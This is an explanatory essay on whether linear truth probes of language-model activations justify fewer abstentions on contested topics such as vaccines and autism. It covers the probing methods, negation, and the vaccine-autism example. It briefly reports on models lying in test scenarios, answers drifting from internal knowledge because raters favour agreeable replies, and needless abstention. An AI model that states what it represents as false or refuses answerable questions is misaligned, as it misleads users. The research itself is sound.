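# Should evidence that language models represent truth internally make them less cautious on contested topics?

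## What is the argument from truth representations to less caution?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers can often tell whether a statement is true from patterns in the numbers a model computes while processing it, sometimes even when the model's own answer repeats a popular falsehood. They call these patterns truth representations. Some people infer that models contain more accurate information than their answers convey, and that assistants should therefore answer directly on subjects full of disinformation, where they now often decline to answer.

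Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism. The correct answer is no. The World Health Organization's expert committee on vaccine safety has again found no causal link (WHO, 2025). The committee examined 31 studies published since 2010 and had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012 (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025).

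The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines cause autism still circulates widely. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 66 percent had heard or read that the link had been proven, compared with 65 percent in 2023. Official sources now lend the claim support. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a web page denying any link with one stating that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that President Trump had publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, while research by the US health secretary had yet to produce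 evidence of a link.

The assistant could respond to the parent in three ways. It could say that vaccines do not cause autism and that large studies have found no link. It could answer with stated uncertainty, for instance by saying that a link is very unlikely and that it is about 98 percent confident. Or it could abstain, giving no answer and perhaps advising the parent to ask a doctor.

Hedging means answering with stated uncertainty, and researchers often group it with abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but puts expressed uncertainty on the same spectrum. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, instructs its automated judge to treat "I don't know" and expressions of high uncertainty the same way. A question about caution needs to separate the two, because a hedge still tells the parent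 the state of the evidence, while a parent who gets an abstention learns nothing about it and may well conclude that the question is open.

Hedging can also mislead. The CDC's new sentence is a misleading hedge because no set of studies can rule out every possibility, so the same words could be written about almost any harmless exposure. Wording like this could sway many people. In KFF's poll, fewer than one adult in ten firmly believed the autism claim, while at least half called it "probably true" or "probably false". A fifth of adults use AI tools for health advice at least weekly.

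### What researchers read inside a model

A language model starts out with no facts. In the first phase of training, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, geography and medicine, and also about what people tend to assert. Nobody has to label the passages true or false, and a sentence from a medical journal trains the model in the same way as one from an anti-vaccine forum.

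This phase produces a base model. Asked for the capital of France, a base model is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it prompts paired with good responses, after which it replies "Paris", a fact it had already learned. Human raters then rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rank highly. Much of an assistant's caution comes from this stage, because developers write rules for handling sensitive political questions and raters apply them. Some comes from outside the model, through filters and standing instructions that the company adds to the finished product.

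The intuition behind the argument comes from the capital-of-France example, where the base model had the answer stored but did not give it. Researchers look for stored answers directly in a model's activations. A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list, using the tokens that came before. The list at one layer for one piece of text is an activation. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

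A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation, never the text itself, and returns a score for some property such as truth. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here *a* is the activation, *w* is the probe's list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers usually fit *w* and *b* to statements they already know to be true or false. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other, which papers call a truth direction.

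Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes it as measuring whether the probe ranks positive samples above randomly selected negative ones. For example, three true statements and three false ones form nine true-false pairs. If the probe gives the true statement the higher score in eight of those pairs, its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

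AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. A probe that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC of 1.0, though its scores would be useless as probabilities. AUROC also describes only the statements in the test, so a high value on capital cities doesn't show how the probe would do on the vaccine question. A stated probability can be taken at face value only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that it is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence.

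### The argument in five steps

The case for less caution, spelled out, runs like this:

1. The model's activations carry a signal for truth.
2. That signal is separate from the popularity of a claim, meaning how often the training text asserts it, true or not.
3. The signal still works on contested topics.
4. The model's answers follow the signal, or developers can make them follow it.
5. Developers know the chance of error well enough to set a policy.

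The argument shows that assistants should abstain less on contested topics only if all five steps hold. Someone could find each step plausible and still doubt that all five hold. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

If a model has no internal signal for truth, the case for answering has to rest on how accurate its answers are. A probe's high AUROC does not by itself show that such a signal exists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is instead of whether the model believes it.

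Popularity is the most damaging of these rival explanations. It coincides with truth on simple test statements, because many texts say that the capital of France is Paris and hardly any say that it is Rome. A probe that had learned "often asserted" would therefore score as well as one that had learned "true". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which deals with a related ambiguity, concludes that researchers can establish what a probe measures only by using cases in which the candidate targets disagree. If the signal is popularity, it would be stronger for falsehoods that people repeated more often, and an assistant that answered whenever the signal was strong would pass on the most widespread disinformation with the most confidence.

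The vaccine question is a weaker test of this than it seems. Two thirds of Americans have heard the myth, but journalists, doctors and health agencies have repeatedly published the correction, so a model that only followed the majority of its training text might answer correctly.

Failure at the third step would be less dramatic. A signal that worked for capitals and chemical elements but not for disputed claims would still be a real discovery, but it would support direct answers only where assistants already give them. There is some reason to expect this failure, since disputed claims are often vague, partly true or full of technical qualifications, and researchers have few that everybody would label the same way.

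Users read a model's answers, not its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes how answers could diverge from internal representations of truth, since human raters reward answers that are fluent, confident and agreeable, and nothing in that process directly supervises the model's internal states. People cite such a gap as evidence that models contain more accurate information than their answers convey. But this also means the answers are less accurate than the internal representations, so telling models to answer more often, with nothing else changed, produces more of the less accurate output. The representations are a reason to answer more often only once the answers reflect them.

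One candidate tool is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to see whether its output changes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) summarises the typical method, which computes the vector as the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of text. A simpler fix would be available if abstention itself were the distortion. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining, so hints of uncertainty in a prompt can trigger abstention while the middle layers preserve a correct answer. If the same thing happens on contested topics, removing the habit would let models give good answers. But the paper's argument covers problems that a model can solve, and the second and third steps have to establish whether a disputed claim is one of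 those.

Even if the answers do follow a sound signal, a developer still has to weigh answering against abstaining, and the balance depends on how often the answer will be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. If a hundred thousand parents ask about vaccines, an error rate of 1 percent misleads a thousand of them and an error rate of 20 percent misleads twenty thousand. Both error rates are compatible with the same AUROC. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, says that people's trust in an AI source should be sensitive to how reliable the source is. Neither the developer nor the parents can adjust their trust in this way without knowing the error rate.

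If a step in this argument fails, direct answers lose the support that truth representations were supposed to add, but that doesn't show that assistants should abstain. Developers could justify a direct answer on vaccines without a probe, by checking a large sample of the assistant's answers against the medical evidence.

### Four kinds of contested topic

A contested topic is one on which many people publicly disagree, whether or not the evidence is settled. A truth signal could help a lot with some of these topics and not at all with others.

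Some questions are settled by evidence but disputed in public, such as whether vaccines cause autism and whether humans cause climate change. Timoneda treats the climate question as an empirical one with a scientific consensus. These questions have factual answers, and the training text contains both the evidence for them and the denials. A signal that tracked truth separately from popularity would be well suited to distinguishing the two, and abstention is hardest to defend here. Someone still has to judge which questions are settled. A developer who relied on official US websites would have stopped treating the vaccine question as settled in November 2025, although no new research justified the change.

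Some contested questions are factually unsettled, such as what mainly caused the Bronze Age collapse, the fall of several eastern Mediterranean states around 1200 BC. This question has a true answer, but the surviving evidence doesn't establish it, so an internal truth signal could at most reflect that the evidence is insufficient. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses this example, and its test for overconfidence assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67 percent of the time.

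*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines truth relative to what a model has learned. A statement counts as true if its probability reaches some threshold, false if the probability of its negation does, and neither if both fall short. An ordinary two-way probe lacks the third option, so it returns a score even for statements that are neither. A score near 0.5 might mean that historians are divided, that the model has read little on the subject, or that the statement is unlike anything in the probe's training set. An assistant should tell the user about a division among historians, but the other two possibilities don't reflect the state of the evidence.

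**Disputes of value.** Timoneda's examples of questions with no widely accepted answer are whether abortion should be legal and whether Catalonia should become independent. To fit or check a probe, researchers need statements that they can label true or false, and anyone who labelled "abortion should be legal" would be adding their own view to the data. A probe fitted on geography would return a number for that sentence too, but the number might only reflect which opinion the training text or the raters favoured. Value disputes do contain factual questions, such as what happened to the number of abortions after a law changed, and a truth signal could help with those.

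Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, which makes sense in a study of whether systems take sides. But a fair account of the arguments still answers a user who wants to know what they are.

Some topics are contested because they are too recent for reliable sources. Suppose two governments blame each other a few hours after an explosion. A model trained before the explosion has no information about it in its weights. An assistant can search the web and add what it finds to the prompt, but its activations then depend on those early reports. If the reports are wrong, an internal signal could at most indicate that a claim conflicts with what the model learned earlier about the places and people involved.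 It could not reveal what caused the explosion, so the assistant would do better to tell the user who has claimed what and that nobody has confirmed it yet.

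## How is a truth direction found, and why would one exist?

The first step of the argument is that a model's activations carry a signal for truth. To look for this signal, researchers collect statements they can label true or false, run each one through the model and save an activation, fit a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones, and test that direction on statements about a different subject.

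Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true sentence from one row of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made it false by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. The true and false sentences therefore have nearly the same wording, so a probe can't easily separate them by style. The scientific facts came from ChatGPT, and the researchers dropped 48 that a human checker had questioned. This selection removes any claim that people might argue about, so the method starts from the least contested statements available.

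Researchers usually save the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) preferred the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true. Researchers also have to choose a layer. Early layers mostly reflect the words, the last ones mostly reflect the choice of the next token, and the best results tend to come from the layers in between. *LUMOS* (2026) applied Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data.

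### Fitting the direction

The simplest way to fit a direction is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here μ⁺ is the true average and μ⁻ the false one. A new activation *a* gets a score that depends on which side of the midpoint *m* between the two averages it falls:

$$s = \theta \cdot (a - m)$$

A positive score counts as true and a negative one as false.

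Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones average (0, 1). The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new statement with the activation (1.6, 3) differs from the midpoint by (0.6, 2), so its score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 1.2, and the probe classifies it as true. The second number doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. A value of 3 might mean the statement is unlike anything in the training set, but the score doesn't reflect that.

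Applying the S-shaped function σ to 1.2 gives 0.77, which looks like a probability, but there is no reason to treat it as one. If every number in the activations were twice as large, the score would be 4.8 and the result 0.99, even though the statements and the model's information about them would not change.

The main alternative is logistic regression. It uses the formula for *p* given earlier and searches for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

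$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum is small when the probe gives true statements values near 1 and false statements values near 0.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that longer sentences shift the activation diagonally, in the direction (1, 1), whether or not they are true. A long false statement could then land at (2, 3), where the difference of means gives it a score of 2 and misclassifies it as true. Logistic regression would tend towards a direction like (1, −1), which ignores diagonal shifts. Along that direction, the true average is at 1, and the false average and the long false statement are both at −1. Logistic regression classifies better here, but truth still shifts the activation by (2, 0), not along (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark raised this problem, which affects what happens when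 researchers use a direction to alter a model's behaviour.

The simple method, a difference of means, is often good enough for classification alone. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed one from only fifty labelled questions in models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Logistic regression on the same questions came within 2.1 percentage points of the difference of means' accuracy.

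What they subtracted mattered far more. Subtracting the activation for a question alone from the activation for the question with its correct answer gave a direction that mostly reflected whether an answer was present, right or wrong. With Google's small Gemma-2-2B, choosing the option that scored highest along this direction gave 28 percent correct answers on a multiple-choice science test. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised this to 67 percent. A direction found this way captures whatever differs on average between two sets of text, so it should be called a truth direction only if truth is all that differs.

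### What the early probes found

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe instead of a linear one. They trained it on five of their six topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising which cities are in which countries. On average, it correctly classified 71 percent of the unseen statements using activations from Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 percent using those from the newer Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 92 percent on cities to 69 percent on chemical elements. They attributed this difference to how much the model had read about each topic.

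They also trained the same classifier on activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. It scored 54 percent, so the wording alone probably did not reveal the answers. Asking OPT directly, with several labelled examples in the prompt, did no better than the BERT classifier. OPT's own answers were therefore less accurate than the classifier trained on its activations, which gave early support to the idea that models hold more accurate information than they output.

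In one example, the probe's scores clearly did not just follow the probability of the sentence, though they could still have followed the popularity of the claim. OPT assigned a higher probability to "The Earth is flat like a pancake" than to "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first at 0.01 and the second at 0.62. A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and word choice, so the flat-Earth sentence can be more probable even though far more writers say that the Earth is round. The probe also gave 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, so unfamiliar wording could still lower its scores.

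The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT itself had written. It classified about 70 percent of them as true, although only 49 percent were, and its accuracy was at most 64 percent. Raising the cut-off for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71 percent. An assistant that used the original cut-off to decide when to answer would have stated many false sentences.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

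All these probes depend on human labels, which include any mistakes the labellers make. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded an activation for each version. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and treated the "No" versions the same way. They then searched for a linear probe whose outputs *p*⁺ (for "Yes") and *p*⁻ (for "No") minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

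$$L = \left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes the smaller output towards 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5 the loss is 0.25, and with 0.9 for both versions it is 1.45. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS separates the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score.

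Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the models' own answers and 84 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80 to 71 percent, while CCS on the same model's activations stayed above 82 percent. A series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from the model copying the errors.

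A deeper weakness of CCS is that many properties besides truth follow the same rule of logic. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a zero-loss probe can be built this way from any yes-no property of a question.

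The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a search would find them. They gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

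In another experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and assigned her a random verdict on each review. The probes then predicted Alice's verdict, whatever the review said. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether her verdict matched the proposed answer. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful on contested topics. Representing what different political groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs could satisfy the CCS loss as well as the truth does.

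*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Labels prevent a probe from picking out a feature unrelated to truth, such as bananas, but they can't exclude one that coincides with truth throughout the labelled set.

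### From classifying to intervening

Marks and Tegmark tried to rule out one such feature, the probability of the text. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of the first two. Negation reverses the usual link between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates "France" as the most likely country. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words and −0.89 when they were negated.

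Marks and Tegmark then fitted probes to text that contained no factual claims, labelled only by whether its last word was likely. On sets where likely statements tended to be false, these probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements. Probes fitted to true and false statements generalized much better, at least in the larger models. When trained only on comparisons of numbers, they correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations. So the direction reflects more than how likely the text is. Truth probes can still fail when the wording or subject changes in other ways. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from being "commonly believed", because all the statements were uncontroversial.

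A probe's high accuracy on a new topic shows that an activation contains information related to truth, but not that the model uses it. The probe can pick up incidental information that later layers ignore. Researchers can test for use more directly with interventions such as steering. If changing an activation changes the output while the input text stays the same, the rest of the model depends on what the researcher changed.

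Marks and Tegmark first looked for which activations to intervene on. They gave a model two statements labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and measured the probability of each label coming next. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Only a few of these replacements moved the model towards "TRUE", including those at the end of the statement.

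Next they added a truth direction at those positions while the model labelled false translations from Spanish. They scaled it so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If *D* is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

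Suppose *D* averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the false statements to 0.42. The effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements to see whether the model would reject them. The results for Llama 2 13B were:

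| Text used to fit the direction | Method | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no facts | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's true/false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. The three methods had classified these translations about equally well, but their effects on the model differed greatly. This fits the earlier example, in which logistic regression separated true from false statements well without finding the direction in which truth changes the model's representations.

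The last row complicates the claim that the model was using a representation of truth. A direction fitted to text containing no facts also had a large effect, although its probes classified poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because likely translations are nearly always true. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a direction without showing what the direction represents. Their model also only had to give a one-word verdict, which is quite different from answering a parent's question about vaccines.

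### Why predicting text would produce the signal

Training text isn't labeled as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would represent truth at all. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that representing truth helps a model predict what comes next. For example, a writer is fairly likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people used to believe this, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by moving on to the other planets.

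In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a version of this idea into a model small enough to analyse. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Oslo Japan Lima".

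Consider predicting the last token when ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible capitals. A model that has memorised the capitals but ignores whether the first pair was correct can give "Tokyo" a probability of at most 0.8 + 0.2/100, or about 0.80. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of "Tokyo" after "France Paris", and can spread its prediction over all the capitals after "France Oslo". With many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction error approaches

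$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. Training rewards any saving, so even rare falsehoods give the model a reason to represent whether the text so far is true.

Ravfogel and colleagues also traced how their one-layer model does this. The attribute the model has stored for France and the attribute in the text enter the activation with opposite signs. If the text gives Paris, they largely cancel, which leaves an activation with a smaller overall size. A normalisation step, which most language models have, then rescales the activation to a fixed overall size, which magnifies what remains, including the prediction of "Tokyo". If the text gives Oslo, nothing cancels and the prediction stays weak. The rescaling also moves true and false examples to opposite sides of a boundary that a linear probe can find and that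 doesn't exist before this step.

When 99 percent of the training examples were true, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could not separate true from false until about 7,500. Small models trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences, either both true or both false, also memorised the facts before a probe could separate true from false. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times as likely after true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations after false sentences tended to make the correct completion more likely again.

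The evidence for the assumption that falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels indicate whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe their mechanism as one of possibly several ways a truth direction could arise.

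*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the writer a larger role in the explanation. Training text comes from many sources, and a model predicts a passage better if it can infer what kind of source produced it. Accurate sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona" and predict that a writer who fits it will be right about other subjects too.

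One test of this idea used Alpaca, an early assistant model, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe that saw only the question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the coming answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32 to 58 percent, as judged by people. Training it on false answers cut the share to 7 percent. This fits the idea that training selects a persona instead of teaching facts one by one. However, "no" is often the right answer in this question set, so the model may partly have learned to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

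A more controlled experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, and each simulated writer tended to use one or the other. When some writers in the training data were reliable across all operators, the trained model predicted that a new writer who had been right about three operators would be right about a fourth. When every writer was right about some operators and wrong about others, it predicted that the same new writer would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar writer in the training data had been wrong about it.

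Joshi and colleagues could also recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from the same activations. Finding the correct answer inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model treats it as correct.

### Falsehoods from reputable-looking sources

Neither team tested a falsehood that reputable-looking sources repeat, but both accounts have implications for one. For Ravfogel and colleagues, the true attribute is simply the one that appears most often with a subject in training. Their false examples are random, so no single error ever becomes common. If one did become the most common answer, the model would store it, and the correct answer would then produce the mismatch that marks a statement as false. On the persona hypothesis, the result depends more on who repeats the claim. Taken in their pure forms, the two accounts predict that a truth probe would classify a false claim as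 follows:

| The false claim | Co-occurrence model | Persona hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, reputable-looking sources | True | True |
| Most common answer, disreputable sources | True | False |
| Minority answer, reputable-looking sources | False | True |

Real models may combine both mechanisms, and other evidence in the text could override either one. But under both accounts, the probe would classify a false claim as true if the claim is widespread and comes from sources people trust, as in the first row.

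Joshi and colleagues used the CDC, on the safety of COVID vaccines, as an example of a source whose statements a model might learn to treat as truthful. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has carried its misleading sentence about infant vaccines and autism in the same official style. The persona hypothesis implies that a model trained on that page would tend to group the sentence with the agency's accurate ones. In the co-occurrence model, one page would make little difference as long as most of the training text still contradicted the idea of a link.

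## Does one truth direction work across topics, wordings and conversations?

Both explanations of the truth direction deal with short, plain statements, but people who argue about vaccines deny things, string claims together, mention their own qualifications and carry on for many messages. A probe trained on plain statements is useful in those arguments only if the direction it found still separates true claims from false ones.

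### Negated sentences

Early probes failed when the word "not" was added to a statement. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied Azaria and Mitchell's method to Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes did well on plain statements, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on the plain versions of the same sentences, plus 550 labelled negations about companies, and the results were still poor. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reported in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

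CCS did no better, although its loss rewards consistency between a statement and its negation. Its probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, and the lowest possible accuracy for CCS is 50 percent.

This failure matters for the vaccine question because the correct answer, like many corrections of popular myths, is a negation. A probe trained on affirmative sentences might score both "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" as false.

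A result far below chance is still informative, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 separates true from false statements quite well but ranks them in the wrong order. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the reversal with two directions. A general direction places true statements on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, while a polarity-sensitive direction places true affirmative statements on one side and true negated statements on the other. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a blend of the two.

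Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computes both directions from averages. Let *t*ₐ be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and *t*ₙ the same difference for negated statements. Up to scale, the general direction *t*_G and the polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P are

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

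Suppose each activation contains only two numbers, with *t*ₐ = (1, 2) and *t*ₙ = (1, −2). A probe that uses *t*ₐ scores the average true affirmative statement 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points above the average false one. It scores the average true negated statement 3 points below the average false one, because 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. A probe that uses the general direction, (1, 0), scores true statements 1 point higher on average in both cases.

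Vicidomini found this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-direction structure in models from Google and Meta and built a classifier on it. They trained it on simple statements and tested it on 52 scenarios in which Llama 3 8B could lie in its own words. The classifier was about 94 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for CCS. So the negation problem has a workable fix. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of several features, which could stop varying together on new kinds of text. Bürger replied that they could not rule this out.

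### Layers, instructions and difficulty

Whether two directions are needed also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false sentences above true ones (AUROC near 0), but this reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

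At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Having two directions may therefore be a stage in the model's computation more than a permanent feature. A layer can also be a bad choice even when accuracy on affirmative sentences is near-perfect.

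Instructions also affect the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and fitted the probes again. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers, and probes trained without the question became much less accurate at some layers when it was present. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions, so the presence of a request seems to matter more than its wording. A model answering a parent's question is composing an explanation, which differs from both situations, and probes trained on bare statements may not work there.

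The probes also did worse on statements that took more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes for arithmetic also did worse on expressions with more than one operation. The harder statements were longer, which may explain part of the drop, and the largest model had only 9 billion weights. Still, the result fits with *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which truth directions transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions.

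Many political claims have this multi-step form. To check whether unemployment rose faster under one government than under the previous one, a model needs at least four figures and a comparison. A probe that works on stored facts could fail on such a claim even if the model had learned every figure.

### Five types of truth and one type of flattery

Vicidomini tested how well a single direction handles mixed material. A direction computed from pairs of true and false sentences had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts. The AUROC fell to 0.792 on more obscure facts, only 32 percent of which the model could complete correctly, and to 0.638 on a mixture of obscure facts and popular misconceptions. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. But logistic regression, which also produces a single direction, reached 0.841 on the same mixture, so much of the loss came from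 how the simpler method chose its direction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between subjects more widely, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
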